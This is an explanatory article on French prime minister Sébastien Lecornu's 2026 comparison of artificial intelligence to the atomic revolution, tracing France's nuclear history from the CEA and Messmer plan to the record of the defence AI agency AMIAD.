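# Sébastien Lecornu's comparison of artificial intelligence to the atomic revolution

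## What Lecornu said on 11 August 2026

On 11 August 2026, French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu wrote on the social network X that artificial intelligence (AI) is a revolution comparable to that of the atom, and that France had chosen to accelerate. In support, he cited €655 million of extra public investment, a chatbot for public employees, a planned health assistant for patients and a planned platform for public data. The comparison is especially meaningful in France, where the state directed the building of both nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest fleets of nuclear power stations in the second half of the twentieth century.

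Lecornu had been armed forces minister since 2022 when President Emmanuel Macron appointed him prime minister on 9 September 2025. *Il va y avoir des ruptures promet Sébastien Lecornu* (Dhers, 2025) reports that, at the handover from François Bayrou the next day, he promised to work more creatively with the opposition so that parliament could agree on a 2026 budget. He resigned on 6 October, after 28 days by the count in *Sébastien Lecornu, le CDD le plus précaire de la Ve République* (Brunetti, 2025). The previous record for the shortest term was 99 days. Macron then reappointed him, and he presented a government declaration to the lower house of parliament on 14 October (Assemblée nationale, *Séance du mardi 14 octobre 2025*, 2025).

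His second government lasted, and at the start of December 2026 he was considering a reshuffle for January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Lecornu envisage de remanier le gouvernement début janvier, selon des sources concordantes* (2026). Vignal's review of the year, *Budget, fin de vie, crises, tests antidrogue et ambitions* (2026), credits him with getting the 2026 budget through without an absolute majority, but judges that large reforms were out of reach, apart from a law on the end of life. Boursorama's *Lecornu prêt à risquer la censure sur les budgets* (2026) describes him as ready to force the 2027 budgets through under article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets a government pass a text without a vote but exposes it to a motion of censure. When he compared AI to the atomic revolution in August, he therefore had no absolute majority and little more than eight months before the presidential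 election of 18 April and 2 May 2027.

### The wording of the post

Two press accounts report the post's content, but neither prints it in full. Başhoruz (2026), writing in French for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, quotes several phrases. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad gives a longer version in Arabic, which seems to follow the order of the original. The exact French wording is certain only for the phrases Başhoruz quotes.

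The post opens with the comparison: "L'intelligence artificielle est une révolution comparable à celle de l'atome." Lecornu says France must succeed in this "défi historique" (historic challenge). The Arabic version adds that it must do so as it succeeded in the past, and that the country has chosen to speed up. He then says that in the preceding year France had "acté un changement d'échelle" (a change of scale). The verb *acter* means to put a decision formally on record, so Lecornu is claiming that the government has decided on a larger effort, not that the effort has already grown.

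Lecornu then lists four measures. The first is the €655 million, which comes through the investment programme France 2030. The second is the deployment of a "sovereign" conversational assistant shared by all public employees. The third is a trial, by the end of the year, of a public health assistant on Ameli, the public health insurance website and app. The fourth is a new platform that would make public data easier to use in AI applications. Lecornu ends the post by saying he wants AI to strengthen French sovereignty and competitiveness, and to modernise the state.

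In these lines, Lecornu claims that AI will change the world about as much as nuclear science did. He makes a separate claim that France, which did well with nuclear science, can do well again with AI. The second claim rests mostly on the words "as in the past", which survive only in Arabic translation, though Başhoruz's "réussir ce défi historique" is consistent with them.

France 2030, which the post mentions, is the French state's multi-year investment programme for industry and research. Macron launched it in 2021, and the government's secretary-general for investment runs it. The programme was funding AI well before Lecornu's announcement. *France 2030* (2025), a June 2025 press release from info.gouv.fr, presents three new schemes for AI and robotics, including a €30 million research programme.

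In French technology policy, a "sovereign" tool is one under French or European control that a foreign power can neither cut off nor inspect. Few tools fully meet this definition, and members of the government have applied different standards. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, told parliament in June 2026 that France should invest so as to have sovereign solutions whose production chain would lie entirely in France and Europe, according to Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*. Lecornu was less strict on 11 August, saying the government would back French and European products wherever local alternatives existed, according to Sky News Arabia's *فرنسا تخصص 655 مليون يورو إضافية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which cites Bloomberg. His rule would allow the state to buy a French chatbot running on American chips, which would not meet Lescure's standard.

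### How much of it was new

Very little of what Lecornu said on 11 August 2026 was new. He had announced all four measures exactly eight weeks earlier, on Tuesday 16 June, in a video and posts on social media, the day before VivaTech, a large technology fair, was due to open in Paris. Médias24's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires dans l'IA, annonce Lecornu*, the fullest account of the June package, includes three of them: €655 million from France 2030 for purposes ranging from computing capacity to research and industry, the health assistant on Ameli, and the data platform. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) describes the fourth, a common sovereign assistant for all public employees, in almost the same words Lecornu used in August.

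The August post added no money. The sum and the programme are the same as in June, and Valentin's written question in parliament, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, also dates the €655 million to that month. The government had little room to spend more. By the end of August it faced weak growth, interest rates above 4% and a deficit at risk of exceeding its target of 5% of national output, according to Boursorama's *Défis cyber et budgétaire au menu d'un séminaire du gouvernement Lecornu* (2026).

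The "change of scale" was also two months old. On the day of the June announcement, a member of the government told the Assemblée nationale that France now had to change scale, that the prime minister had begun to do so that morning, and that this meant €650 million more in France 2030 (a rounded figure). By August, Lecornu was listing the change of scale among the decisions of the past year.

The four measures had also reached different stages, with the chatbot the furthest along. The DINUM, the state's interministerial digital directorate, ran a trial with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) evaluates that trial. The government then began to extend the tool, called Assistant IA, to about a million people. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in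 AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) compares that figure with a total of 2.6 million civil servants, so the rollout is smaller than the phrase "all public employees" suggests.

The government had committed to spending the €655 million and had said broadly what the money was for. In August, the health assistant and the data platform had been promised but not yet delivered, as Başhoruz notes in closing.

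The date for the health assistant may have been new. Both August accounts mention a trial by the end of the year, while none of the June reports gives a date. Lecornu may, however, have given the date in his June video and reporters left it out. Başhoruz applies the deadline only to the health assistant, whereas the sentence in Sada El-Balad could be read as covering the data platform too. The June wording was simply that Ameli would have an assistant, which implied more than a trial.

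Several parts of the June package are missing from both accounts of the August post. In June Lecornu said that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, was ending its contract with the American data-analysis company Palantir and had chosen a French firm, ChapsVision, to replace it. He also said that the government would consider a ministry's ability to use AI when settling its budget, and he promised the justice and interior ministries access to GenIAl, an AI portal that the armed forces ministry already used. RTL's *"Donner les clés" pour comprendre* (2026) reported a further promise, made three days later, of an hour a week of teaching about AI for pupils in the first year of the lycée from September 2027. It is unclear whether Lecornu left these measures out of the August post or the two accounts omitted them. The four measures that the accounts do mention are all civilian, and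 three are services or tools that a public body would run.

### Timing and coverage

Besides the trade fair, the June announcement was obviously prompted by a US order. The week before, the Trump administration had told the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Médias24 quotes Lecornu as saying that France should not depend on partners able to turn off the tap. Politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the radical left were also calling for independence from the United States.

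Neither account of the August post names an event that prompted it, and the French news about Lecornu that day concerned other things. Journal du Net's *Sébastien Lecornu annonce un plan visant à réduire de 300 millions d'euros* (2026) reported a plan to cut state spending on communication. RTL's *Prioriser la stabilité, exclure les candidats de son gouvernement* (2026) described the prime minister as intent on passing the last budget before the election and keeping his government out of the campaign. The likeliest explanation is that the post was meant to mark the first anniversary of his appointment, which was four weeks away, since it reads as a summary of a year's work.

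The August post also seems to have received less international coverage than the June announcement, which Reuters, Bloomberg and Xinhua reported. The two accounts of the post come from a Turkish agency and an Egyptian website. This limited coverage is a reason not to treat the post as the launch of a new policy.

### From electricity to the atom

In August, Lecornu presented the same measures as he had eight weeks earlier, but he now compared AI to the atomic revolution. In a June post that Yiğit (2026) reported for Anadolu, he had written that AI had already changed people's lives, as electricity did in the past and the internet did thirty years ago. He was already calling AI a revolution then. *France to invest €655 million in AI, set up common chatbot*, Landauro's report for Reuters, quotes a post in which he wrote that France could be "subjected to" this revolution or could lead it.

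The two comparisons emphasise different things. Most people came to know electricity and the internet as users, at home and at work, which fits a chatbot for civil servants and an assistant for patients fairly well. Nuclear technology, by contrast, was developed by governments. Only a few mastered it, at great cost and often in secret, and doing so changed their standing with other countries. The atom is therefore the better image for a prime minister whose subject is sovereignty. It is also more flattering to France than the internet, where American companies came to dominate the services that French people use.

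Lecornu had already made the same comparison in March 2024, when he was armed forces minister. In a speech to students at the École polytechnique, published as Lecornu (2024) in *Ordre du jour*, he said AI would revolutionise how countries wage war or, more important still, avoid it, "comme l'atome en son temps" (like the atom in its day).

That earlier use matters because "l'atome" is ambiguous. In French, the word covers nuclear technology as a whole and can refer to power stations, bombs, or both. Lecornu does not specify in the post which he meant. Sada El-Balad had to choose a meaning to translate the word, and wrote of the revolution of atomic energy, which would suggest electricity to most readers. Başhoruz, writing in French, could keep the original word.

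The content of the post supports the civil reading, since its four measures have no military purpose, and competitiveness and a modern state are benefits one might hope for from an industrial programme. But in 2024 Lecornu was plainly talking about war and deterrence, which supports the military reading. The third aim, sovereignty, fits either. He may well have wanted the word to cover both, as it usually does in French political speech.

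France's measure of success would depend on whether AI is compared to nuclear power stations or to the bomb. If AI is like the power stations, France would have to build a lot of AI capacity at an affordable price and use it across the economy. If it is like the bomb, the size of the industry matters much less, and the aim is to have a capability that adversaries must take into account and that France can keep without depending on its allies.

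## What France did with the atom

On 12 February 2026, while presenting the government's energy plan at a dam in the Jura, Lecornu declared that "le plan Messmer 2 est lancé" and called his predecessor Pierre Messmer a model, according to Le Monde's *Energie : un nouveau cap pour le secteur* (2026). Institut Avant-garde (2026) remarks that he regularly claims Messmer's legacy.

Messmer was prime minister from 1972 to 1974 and launched the rapid construction of nuclear power stations. *De Messmer à Macron, le discours du nucléaire*, by the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, recalls that he had earlier carried out the decision to equip France with nuclear weapons as President Charles de Gaulle's armed forces minister. Lecornu has held the same two posts in the same order. His choice of Messmer as a model makes it more likely that by "l'atome" he means both the power stations and the bomb,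 which originated in the same public body.

### The founding of the CEA

De Gaulle's provisional government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Jean Toutée, a government legal adviser, drafted the founding ordinance. De Gaulle saw it on 14 October and the government approved it on the 18th, according to the CEA's exhibition text *Pioniere von gestern, Wegbereiter von morgen*. The published text is dated 30 October.

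The preamble to the Journal officiel's *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (1945) says that the new body had to be very close to the government, "pour ainsi dire mêlé à lui" (so to speak mixed up with it), because the fate of the country might depend on this branch of science. It also says that the body would achieve nothing without great freedom of action, a requirement in tension with that closeness.

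The drafters kept the CEA close to the government by making the head of government chair its committee. The other members were a high commissioner with a record in atomic research, an administrator-general acting for the government, three more scientists and the head of the committee that coordinated defence research. The high commissioner directed the scientific work while the administrator-general managed the finances, which kept the state in control of its funds and spared the scientists the paperwork. To give the CEA freedom, the drafters let it manage itself under private law and exempted it from the usual financial controls on public bodies. It received an initial 500 million francs and annual funding from the state budget.

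The CEA was put in charge of all French nuclear work, civil and military. It was to pursue research for science, industry and national defence, organise the search for uranium and its mining, build reactors on an industrial scale, and advise the government in international negotiations. For these tasks it took over powers that had belonged to several ministers.

The drafters wrote that the exceptional subject justified this unusual arrangement and that nobody could invoke it as a precedent. But Lecornu later took the CEA as a model for AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency.

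Coutrot (1981), in *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique*, contrasts the speed of the decision to create the CEA with the slow compromises that often mark modernisation when a democracy is working normally. At the time, the provisional government legislated by ordinance, and it approved the one creating the CEA three days before France elected its first post-war assembly. Even after normal politics resumed, successive governments of the Fourth Republic strengthened the CEA, whatever their party.

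### From plutonium to the deterrent

The CEA's first reactor, a research device called Zoé, achieved a chain reaction on 15 December 1948. To build a bomb, France needed either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and it pursued plutonium first. A reactor running on natural uranium turns part of its fuel into plutonium, which chemists can separate out. The separation plant at Marcoule, in the Rhône valley, dates from 1958 and supplied the military programme, according to Global Chance, an association of energy experts. The industry justified the same process on civil grounds only later.

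The state's third five-year plan, for 1957 to 1961, gave the CEA 5 billion francs, or €7.5 billion in 2010 money. The figure comes from *Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire* (2012), a study of the cost of nuclear electricity by the Cour des comptes, the public audit court. The sum covers civil, military and fundamental research together, and the auditors considered any division between civil and military work in the CEA's first years largely arbitrary.

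France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, a little over 14 years after founding the CEA. De Gaulle had returned to power in 1958, but governments of the Fourth Republic had done much of the preparation.

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Beyond a successful test, this required many bombs and a way to deliver them even after an enemy had struck first. Mirage IV bombers carrying nuclear weapons went on alert in 1964, France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, and its first missile submarine began patrolling in 1972. By then, the work had taken more than 25 years and spanned two constitutions.

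### The French reactor and the American licence

The first French nuclear power stations were developed from the same technology. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, opened six gas-graphite reactors between 1963 and 1972, at Chinon, Saint-Laurent and Bugey. The CEA designed the core and EDF designed the plant around it. In this type of reactor, graphite slows the neutrons and a gas carries away the heat. It runs on natural uranium, so France could fuel it without buying enriched uranium from the United States. It also produces plutonium.

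National pride was also involved. In her history of the French nuclear programme, the historian Gabrielle Hecht asks how technical prowess and national glory became synonymous in France as nowhere else. Its French title, *Le Rayonnement de la France*, plays on *rayonnement*, which means both radiation and a country's radiance in the world. France had come out of the war diminished, between two superpowers and with revolts in its colonies, and its leaders turned to large technical projects to recover a distinctive role. Hecht calls the result "technopolitics", meaning that technical decisions were made in light of political considerations. In *The Radiance of France*, a review of the English edition, Hunt quotes her view that engineering choices were "part of a struggle to define Frenchness in the postwar world".

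Her argument helps explain why a prime minister can still mention "the atom" in a short post and expect the French public to think of a success story. It also gives some reason to be cautious about that story, because a project that stands for the nation is hard to judge by its costs and results alone.

In 1969 an interministerial committee ended investment in gas-graphite stations, the French design, according to a briefing file from the CNDP, the national commission for public debate. France turned to the pressurised water reactor, an American type that uses enriched uranium and ordinary water. Framatome, a mostly privately owned French company, held a licence from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. It had paid $1 million for the licence up to 1973, and owed a further 1% of the full construction price of each station.

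The licence was cheap, and the Cour des comptes notes that it spared France most of the development work. But it did not cover reactors above 1,000 megawatts, so in 1975 France negotiated a joint programme to develop the larger sizes. Framatome, the CEA and Westinghouse split the cost of 500 million francs equally. The new reactors also needed enriched uranium, so in 1973 the government decided to build an enrichment plant, which started up in 1979.

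France gained control of this technology after buying it. Its engineers learned to build the American reactor, then to enlarge and fuel it. The first of these reactors would probably not have qualified as sovereign under Lescure's strict standard for AI.

### The Messmer plan

Between October 1973 and March 1974, after the Yom Kippur War, the price of oil rose from $2.59 to $11.65 a barrel. France was badly exposed. As a Works in Progress essay on the plan points out, France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, whereas Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal and Britain also expected oil from the North Sea.

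On 6 March 1974, Messmer's government decided to build 13 reactors of 900 MW within two years. President Georges Pompidou was dying, and Messmer was in practice running the country. EDF ordered 16 reactors that year, doubling the national order book.

Teaching notes from the École normale supérieure (ENS, 2011) describe EDF as the sole operator, the owner of the projects and the architect-engineer in charge of building them. Framatome supplied the reactors and Alsthom the turbines, while the CEA handled research, fuel and safety. No rival utility could order a different model, and a manufacturer that won EDF's business could count on years of identical orders.

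EDF built the reactors in three standard sizes: 34 of 900 MW, then 20 of 1,300 MW and finally four of 1,450 MW. It built most of them in pairs. Going by the average date for each pair, 44 of the 58 entered service between February 1978 and September 1987. The last two pairs, at Chooz and Civaux, followed in 2000 and 2002. EDF's own history, *L'énergie des Français depuis 80 ans*, instead gives a figure of 56 reactors built between 1974 and 1989.

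Building reactors in series saved money within a site. The first pair at Tricastin cost €2.19 billion in 2010 euros and the second €1.51 billion, partly because the two pairs shared some installations. Dampierre, Gravelines and Paluel show the same pattern. Over the whole programme, however, costs rose with each generation of reactors. Construction cost about €0.84 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, the first station, and €1.64 million at Chooz. The Cour des comptes attributes this increase in particular to stricter regulation.

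EDF paid for all this over a long time. In 1996 it estimated that 50% of the money had come from its own revenue, 42% from borrowing and 8% from state capital. Its total debt grew from €7.7 billion in 1975 to €46.3 billion in 1990. Lenders treated this debt as the state's, so EDF borrowed at close to the government's rate and paid nothing for the guarantee. The state also accepted a 3 to 6% return on its capital, well below what its planners prescribed for public companies.

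EDF was lucky too. In 1979 long-term public bonds paid 10.63% while prices rose by 10.26%, so borrowing cost almost nothing in real terms. But from 1981 to 1983 the state, which owned EDF, held electricity prices down to fight inflation, and EDF lost €2.8 billion.

The programme raised nuclear power's share of French electricity from less than a tenth to about three quarters by 1990, and the share later came close to 80%. It was 65% in 2023 and 67% in 2024. In July 2026 the senators Rapin and Somon (2026) put it at 66% of net production. The government now presents this supply as an attraction for data centres.

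The plan had less effect on France's overall energy use. Electricity makes up only about a quarter of the energy that French consumers and businesses use, and fossil fuels still provide around 60%. Importing them cost €58 billion in 2024, according to Le Monde. The plan was meant to reduce dependence on oil, but fifty years later Lecornu was still describing fossil fuels as a formidable problem of sovereignty.

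EDF also built more than it needed at the time. In 1983 and 1986 it delayed opening finished or nearly finished reactors to avoid excess capacity.

### What the programme cost

In May 2011, two months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the then prime minister asked the Cour des comptes to establish the cost of nuclear electricity. In January 2012, the auditors put total past investment at €188 billion in 2010 euros.

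| Past investment | Billions of 2010 euros |
|---|---|
| The 58 reactors, with interest during construction | 96 |
| First-generation reactors | 6 |
| Fuel plants, share serving French reactors | 19 |
| Civil research and development, 1957–2010 | 55 |
| Superphénix | 12 |
| Total | 188 |

This total leaves out the bomb, the electricity grid, research before 1957 and major maintenance since the reactors opened. It also leaves out future costs, which the Cour des comptes estimated separately at €79.4 billion, including €18.4 billion to dismantle the reactors and €28.4 billion to manage waste over the long term. The auditors thought these sums would probably rise because the plan for burying the longest-lived waste was not yet final.

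Including a return on capital, the cost came to €49.50 per megawatt-hour of reactor output in 2010. More recent figures use other methods and later prices, so they are not directly comparable. France's energy regulator puts the cost of production from the existing reactors at €60.70 per megawatt-hour for 2026 to 2030, in 2022 euros. The Cour des comptes' *La maintenance du parc électronucléaire d'EDF en France* (2025) put the cost of running them for 60 years at €51, in 2023 euros, according to Particle News' *French Audit Court Backs 60-Year Nuclear Life Extensions*. The auditors considered that very competitive with new capacity. By then, maintenance cost more than €6 billion a year.

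On these figures, the main fleet was a good investment. France spent an enormous sum, much of it long before seeing any benefit, but the reactors still produce fairly cheap power four decades later.

### Superphénix and Flamanville 3

The same institutions also produced expensive failures. Superphénix, which EDF and its Italian and German partners launched in 1974, was a fast breeder, a reactor that makes new fuel as it runs. Planners expected uranium to become scarce, so a reactor that could get up to 50 times more energy from it looked essential. Superphénix joined the grid in January 1986 but ran for only ten months in total up to 1994. EDF then turned it into a research tool, and it closed in 1997. The €12 billion in the table does not include the cost of dismantling it.

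The CEA spent about €590 million on a chemical process for enriching uranium and €1.5 billion on a laser process, both in 2010 euros, but industry adopted neither. In 2004 the French nuclear industry chose a centrifuge technology from the European company Urenco.

Flamanville 3, in Normandy, was supposed to begin a new generation of French reactors. It is an EPR, a larger and more complex pressurised water reactor. In 2006 EDF expected to build it for about €3.3 billion and connect it to the grid in mid-2012. EDF connected it on 21 December 2024. The Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025) puts the total cost at €23.7 billion in 2023 euros.

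Those two sums measure different things, though press reports often compare them. The higher one includes interest and other costs that the first estimate left out, and it is in later euros. Measured on the same basis, in 2015 euros, construction costs rose fourfold, from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion. Per megawatt, €13.2 billion is roughly six times the average cost of the older fleet.

According to the Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2022), EDF and its suppliers underestimated how hard the reactor would be to build and overestimated their own ability to build it. The long gap since the last projects was a major cause. I'MTech's *A New Nuclear Plan for France?* describes how engineering teams lose their skills when they have nothing to build and experienced engineers retire. France lost some of these skills even though it had the drawings, factories and safety rules.

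The Flamanville reactor reached full power in December 2025. In September 2026 EDF shut it down for a planned 350 days to inspect it completely for the first time and replace the reactor vessel's lid, which had long-known defects, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*.

Lecornu's "Messmer 2" depends on a simplified version of this design, the EPR2. The plan confirms six reactors, with eight more as an option, and the first should open in 2038 at the earliest. The expected construction cost of the six rose from €51.7 billion in the 2022 estimate to €67.4 billion at the end of 2023, in 2020 euros. France had 44 reactors running within about 14 years of deciding on the original plan, whereas it hopes to have one EPR2 running within 16 years of President Macron's announcement.

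### Decisions without parliament

Neither the founding of the CEA nor the 1974 decision went through a full parliamentary debate. Much of the thinking behind the Messmer plan came from PEON, a consultative commission of officials and nuclear industry representatives. The ENS notes cite historians who call this a "technocratic" model of decision-making and ask whether it sidelined politicians.

Opposition to civil nuclear power was marginal in the 1974 presidential election. It became widespread once EDF started choosing sites, but by then the orders were in place.

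The habit has lasted. In 2012 the Cour des comptes observed that by failing to invest in replacements, France had implicitly decided either to run its reactors beyond 40 years or to move quickly to other energy sources. It asked for an explicit, openly debated strategy. Lecornu's government nevertheless issued the 2026 energy plan by decree. The far right and the radical left objected, and a speaker in the Sénat reminded Lecornu of his promise that debate in every field would go as far as a vote.

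The closed circle behind the Messmer plan also pressed on with Superphénix, and its insulation from politics protected bad choices as well as good ones. Supporters of the plan can fairly reply that it was meant to be fast, and that a long debate in 1974 might have produced fewer reactors at a higher price.

### The conditions of success

Comparing France's main reactor fleet, which did well, with Superphénix and Flamanville 3, which did badly, suggests five conditions for success. These conditions come from one country and one industry, and they fit the power stations better than the bomb, which needed a protected budget and French know-how but no mass production.

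- The country had a single public buyer. EDF chose the design, ordered it in bulk and then had to live with it, because it also ran the reactors.
- The money was patient. EDF waited more than three years on average between paying for construction and producing power, and its debt peaked 16 years after the plan began.
- French engineers controlled the know-how. The design could come from abroad as long as they could build, modify and fuel the reactors themselves, and they had to keep building to keep the skill.
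- The design was stable. Repeating it brought speed and easier maintenance, at the risk of a common fault: in 2022, checks and repairs for corrosion took many reactors out of service and cut nuclear output to its lowest level since 1988.
- Output was easy to measure. Anyone could count the megawatts installed and the hours a reactor ran, so poor performance showed. In 2010 French reactors were available 78.5% of the time, against 90.4% in the United States, and EDF had to spend more on maintenance.

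## Lecornu's first use of the comparison and the defence AI agency

Lecornu first compared AI to the atom on 8 March 2024, when he announced the creation of AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. He was speaking to student officers at the École polytechnique, an engineering school in Palaiseau, south of Paris, that the ministry oversees. AMIAD is the only institution he has expressly modelled on the CEA, so its record gives some idea of what the comparison means in practice.

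### The speech at the École polytechnique

Lecornu opened by naming three former students of the school, Audran, Chevallier and Carayol, as pioneers of nuclear deterrence. He then listed the fields in which the great powers were competing, including space, the seabed and quantum technology. Of these, he likened only AI to the atom, for its power to change how countries fight or avoid wars.

Lecornu argued that great powers now compete in laboratories and factories as much as on battlefields, and that a country that fails to master a decisive technology will have to rely on those that do. He presented the CEA as the start of France's policy of deterrence, and said AMIAD would likewise let France master AI "pour ne pas dépendre des autres puissances" (so as not to depend on other powers). He thought France could become one of the three nations that counted in AI.

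The CEA's founding ordinance gave it responsibilities in science and industry as well as defence. Lecornu described only its military role, which suited the agency he was announcing.

Lecornu did not explain how AI would help to avoid war, and AI has no obvious equivalent to nuclear retaliation. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, later suggested a more modest link, in which AI supports nuclear weapons rather than doing the same job. At a hearing on 29 January 2025, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), he said the ministry needed its own skills, particularly for AI that serves the nuclear deterrent.

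### The agency's task and money

The government created AMIAD by decree with effect from 1 May 2024, less than two months after the speech. Rondepierre, a graduate of the École polytechnique, had come from Google DeepMind. The agency's headquarters and technical staff are at Bruz, near Rennes, on a site belonging to the DGA, the state's arms procurement directorate. Its researchers work at Palaiseau.

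Under the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024), the agency's technical staff build or commission AI tools, advise the armed forces, and certify defence AI products where needed. The tools include office software, systems for analysing intelligence and planning operations, and AI that runs inside missiles and aircraft.

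Rondepierre told MPs that the ministry had outsourced its technical work in recent decades, and that AI required it to bring those skills back in-house. He believes only people who build AI systems really understand them. He still buys from companies when the quality, price and timing are right, but he wants engineers who could do the work themselves if a supplier withdrew.

Lecornu told the newspaper Les Echos that AMIAD would receive around €300 million a year, according to Research Professional News. This would have used all of the €2 billion that the government had already promised for defence AI between 2024 and 2030. Ten months later, Rondepierre said that the minister had announced €1.8 billion, but that many of the programmes it covered, including work on autonomous combat drones, remained with the DGA. AMIAD therefore controls less money than Lecornu's figure implied, but how much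 less is unclear, partly because the defence budget spreads AI research over several headings.

### What it had delivered by late 2026

Lecornu promised 300 engineers and doctoral researchers for AMIAD, and the ministry later set the end of 2026 as the target date. The latest official count seems to be from Rondepierre, who told MPs that there were 105 people at Bruz on 1 January 2025, about 50 of them experts from existing ministry teams. Recruitment was ahead of schedule then, and he said that pay was no longer an obstacle, although the agency could not match private salaries. He also expected many of his recruits to leave for companies eventually. It is not publicly known whether AMIAD has reached 300.

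Lecornu had promised that Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI would enter service in 2025. In October 2024 the ministry gave the contract to the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange, according to Ministère des Armées (2024). The machine, Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien in Suresnes, just outside Paris. It is not connected to the internet, and only French citizens with security clearance may maintain it. OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) dates the inauguration to early September 2025. By June 2026 the ministry was using it to train models on classified data, so Lecornu kept this promise, at least in substance.

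**GenIAl**, the ministry's AI portal, opened in December 2024 and offers a chatbot, translation and summaries. It runs on the ministry's own network, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The portal had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). It is AMIAD's most visible success, although LeMagIT attributes it to a separate data and AI centre within the ministry, and the ministry describes it as joint work. GenIAl is an office tool and falls short of the change in warfare that Lecornu described.

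AMIAD signed a first memorandum with the French company Mistral AI on 4 March 2025, when Lecornu opened the Palaiseau research centre. It covered joint research, for example on robotics and on models small enough to run inside equipment, and turning some of the results into products. A full framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. This agreement, which AMIAD manages, gives every part of the ministry access to Mistral's models, software and engineers, with the models running on French infrastructure. It also covers several public bodies under the ministry, including the CEA, the institution Lecornu took as his model.

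By October 2026 the ministry was using Mistral's models for tasks such as drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026).

Results are most limited for systems in the field. Rondepierre mentioned an anti-drone gun with AI-assisted aiming, which the army had shown at an exercise, and tools already in use for detecting disinformation campaigns. AMIAD's best-known project is Pendragon, a unit of 75 drones and ground robots meant to coordinate with one another to reach a military objective. Lecornu launched it in March 2025, and Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense* gives 2027 as the date for its army deployment. In June 2026 AMIAD was still demonstrating parts of it in an enclosed flight area at Bruz, according to the programme in Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin,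 ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026). The demonstrations included automated target identification and firing, and the pursuit of a drone.

Arcadia is a command system backed by Mistral AI and the defence manufacturers Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reports that France has failed, at least for now, to win European funding for it because the project was too exclusively French. The winning projects each involved about ten manufacturers from several countries. The national control that Lecornu wanted from defence AI counted against Arcadia in the funding decision.

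Much of this is reasonable for an agency less than three years old. France took more than 14 years to go from founding the CEA to testing a bomb. But AI hardware ages much faster than a reactor. Rondepierre warned MPs that Asgard would be obsolete within a few years and that the ministry would have to plan to replace it.

### Criticism from parliament

No public audit of AMIAD seems to exist, so most of the evidence about its results comes from the ministry. The most detailed outside criticism dates from October 2024, when the MP Anne Le Hénanff examined defence AI for the Assemblée nationale. She welcomed the agency and supported placing it directly under the minister. But she found that several departments had started similar projects, and that manufacturers worried about having too many official contacts. At least five other bodies also worked on defence AI, including the DGA's own computing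 centre and a separate agency for defence innovation. She warned that AMIAD must not become "une énième agence dépourvue de prérogatives" (yet another agency without powers).

Access to data was another weakness. The services that hold the most sensitive information are reluctant to share it, and without it there is little data for training AI models on the supercomputer. Rondepierre agreed that this was a serious problem. He said the ministry's secrecy rules were still suited to paper documents locked in safes, whereas AI requires combining intelligence, logistics and tactical data.

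The ministry had tried something similar before. In 2015, Rondepierre designed Artemis.IA, a programme for storing and processing military data. At the 2025 hearing, an MP complained that it had still produced no concrete results. Rondepierre accepted the blame and said the idea had probably come too early.

Procurement has been slow to adapt as well. In November 2026 the DGA was rewriting its contract clauses so that weapons systems could incorporate AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). An agency cannot install even good software on a ship or an aircraft if the manufacturer keeps the system closed.

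### AMIAD and the early CEA

AMIAD resembles the CEA in its closeness to political power. The armed forces minister chairs the executive committee to which AMIAD's director reports, as the head of government did at the CEA. Both bodies were also attempts to bring scattered skills together and move quickly.

AMIAD has a much narrower mandate. Unlike the CEA, it has no civil role, and even in defence it has to negotiate with the armed forces and the DGA.

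AMIAD is also less independent than the CEA. It is an ordinary ministry service, without the CEA's financial freedom or its committee seats for scientists. The permanent members of its executive committee are the chief of the defence staff and the heads of procurement, administration and digital policy. The DGA handles much of its recruitment and day-to-day support. Rondepierre can sign defence contracts. He told MPs that AMIAD would eventually join a new defence digital commissariat, a move the ministry could start considering from the end of 2026. He expected to keep reporting to the minister.

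The CEA's allocation for 1957 to 1961 averaged about €1.5 billion a year in 2010 euros, five times the €300 million that Lecornu announced for AMIAD, before allowing for inflation since 2010. The comparison is rough because the CEA was by then more than a decade old and was paying for reactors and a plutonium plant. Rondepierre said that his means were sufficient for his mission, but accepted that France was not operating on the scale of the United States or China.

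The CEA and AMIAD differ most in how much of the technical chain they control. The CEA's work ran from uranium to plutonium, so France could make a bomb without relying on anyone else for parts. AMIAD controls its data, its staff and the place where its models run, but not the chips. Rondepierre told MPs that the American company Nvidia had a near-monopoly on AI processors, and that the ministry had to buy them through its partners. Mistral AI does not remove this dependence, because it has close ties to Nvidia itself. Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026) notes that the ministry was willing to overlook those ties.

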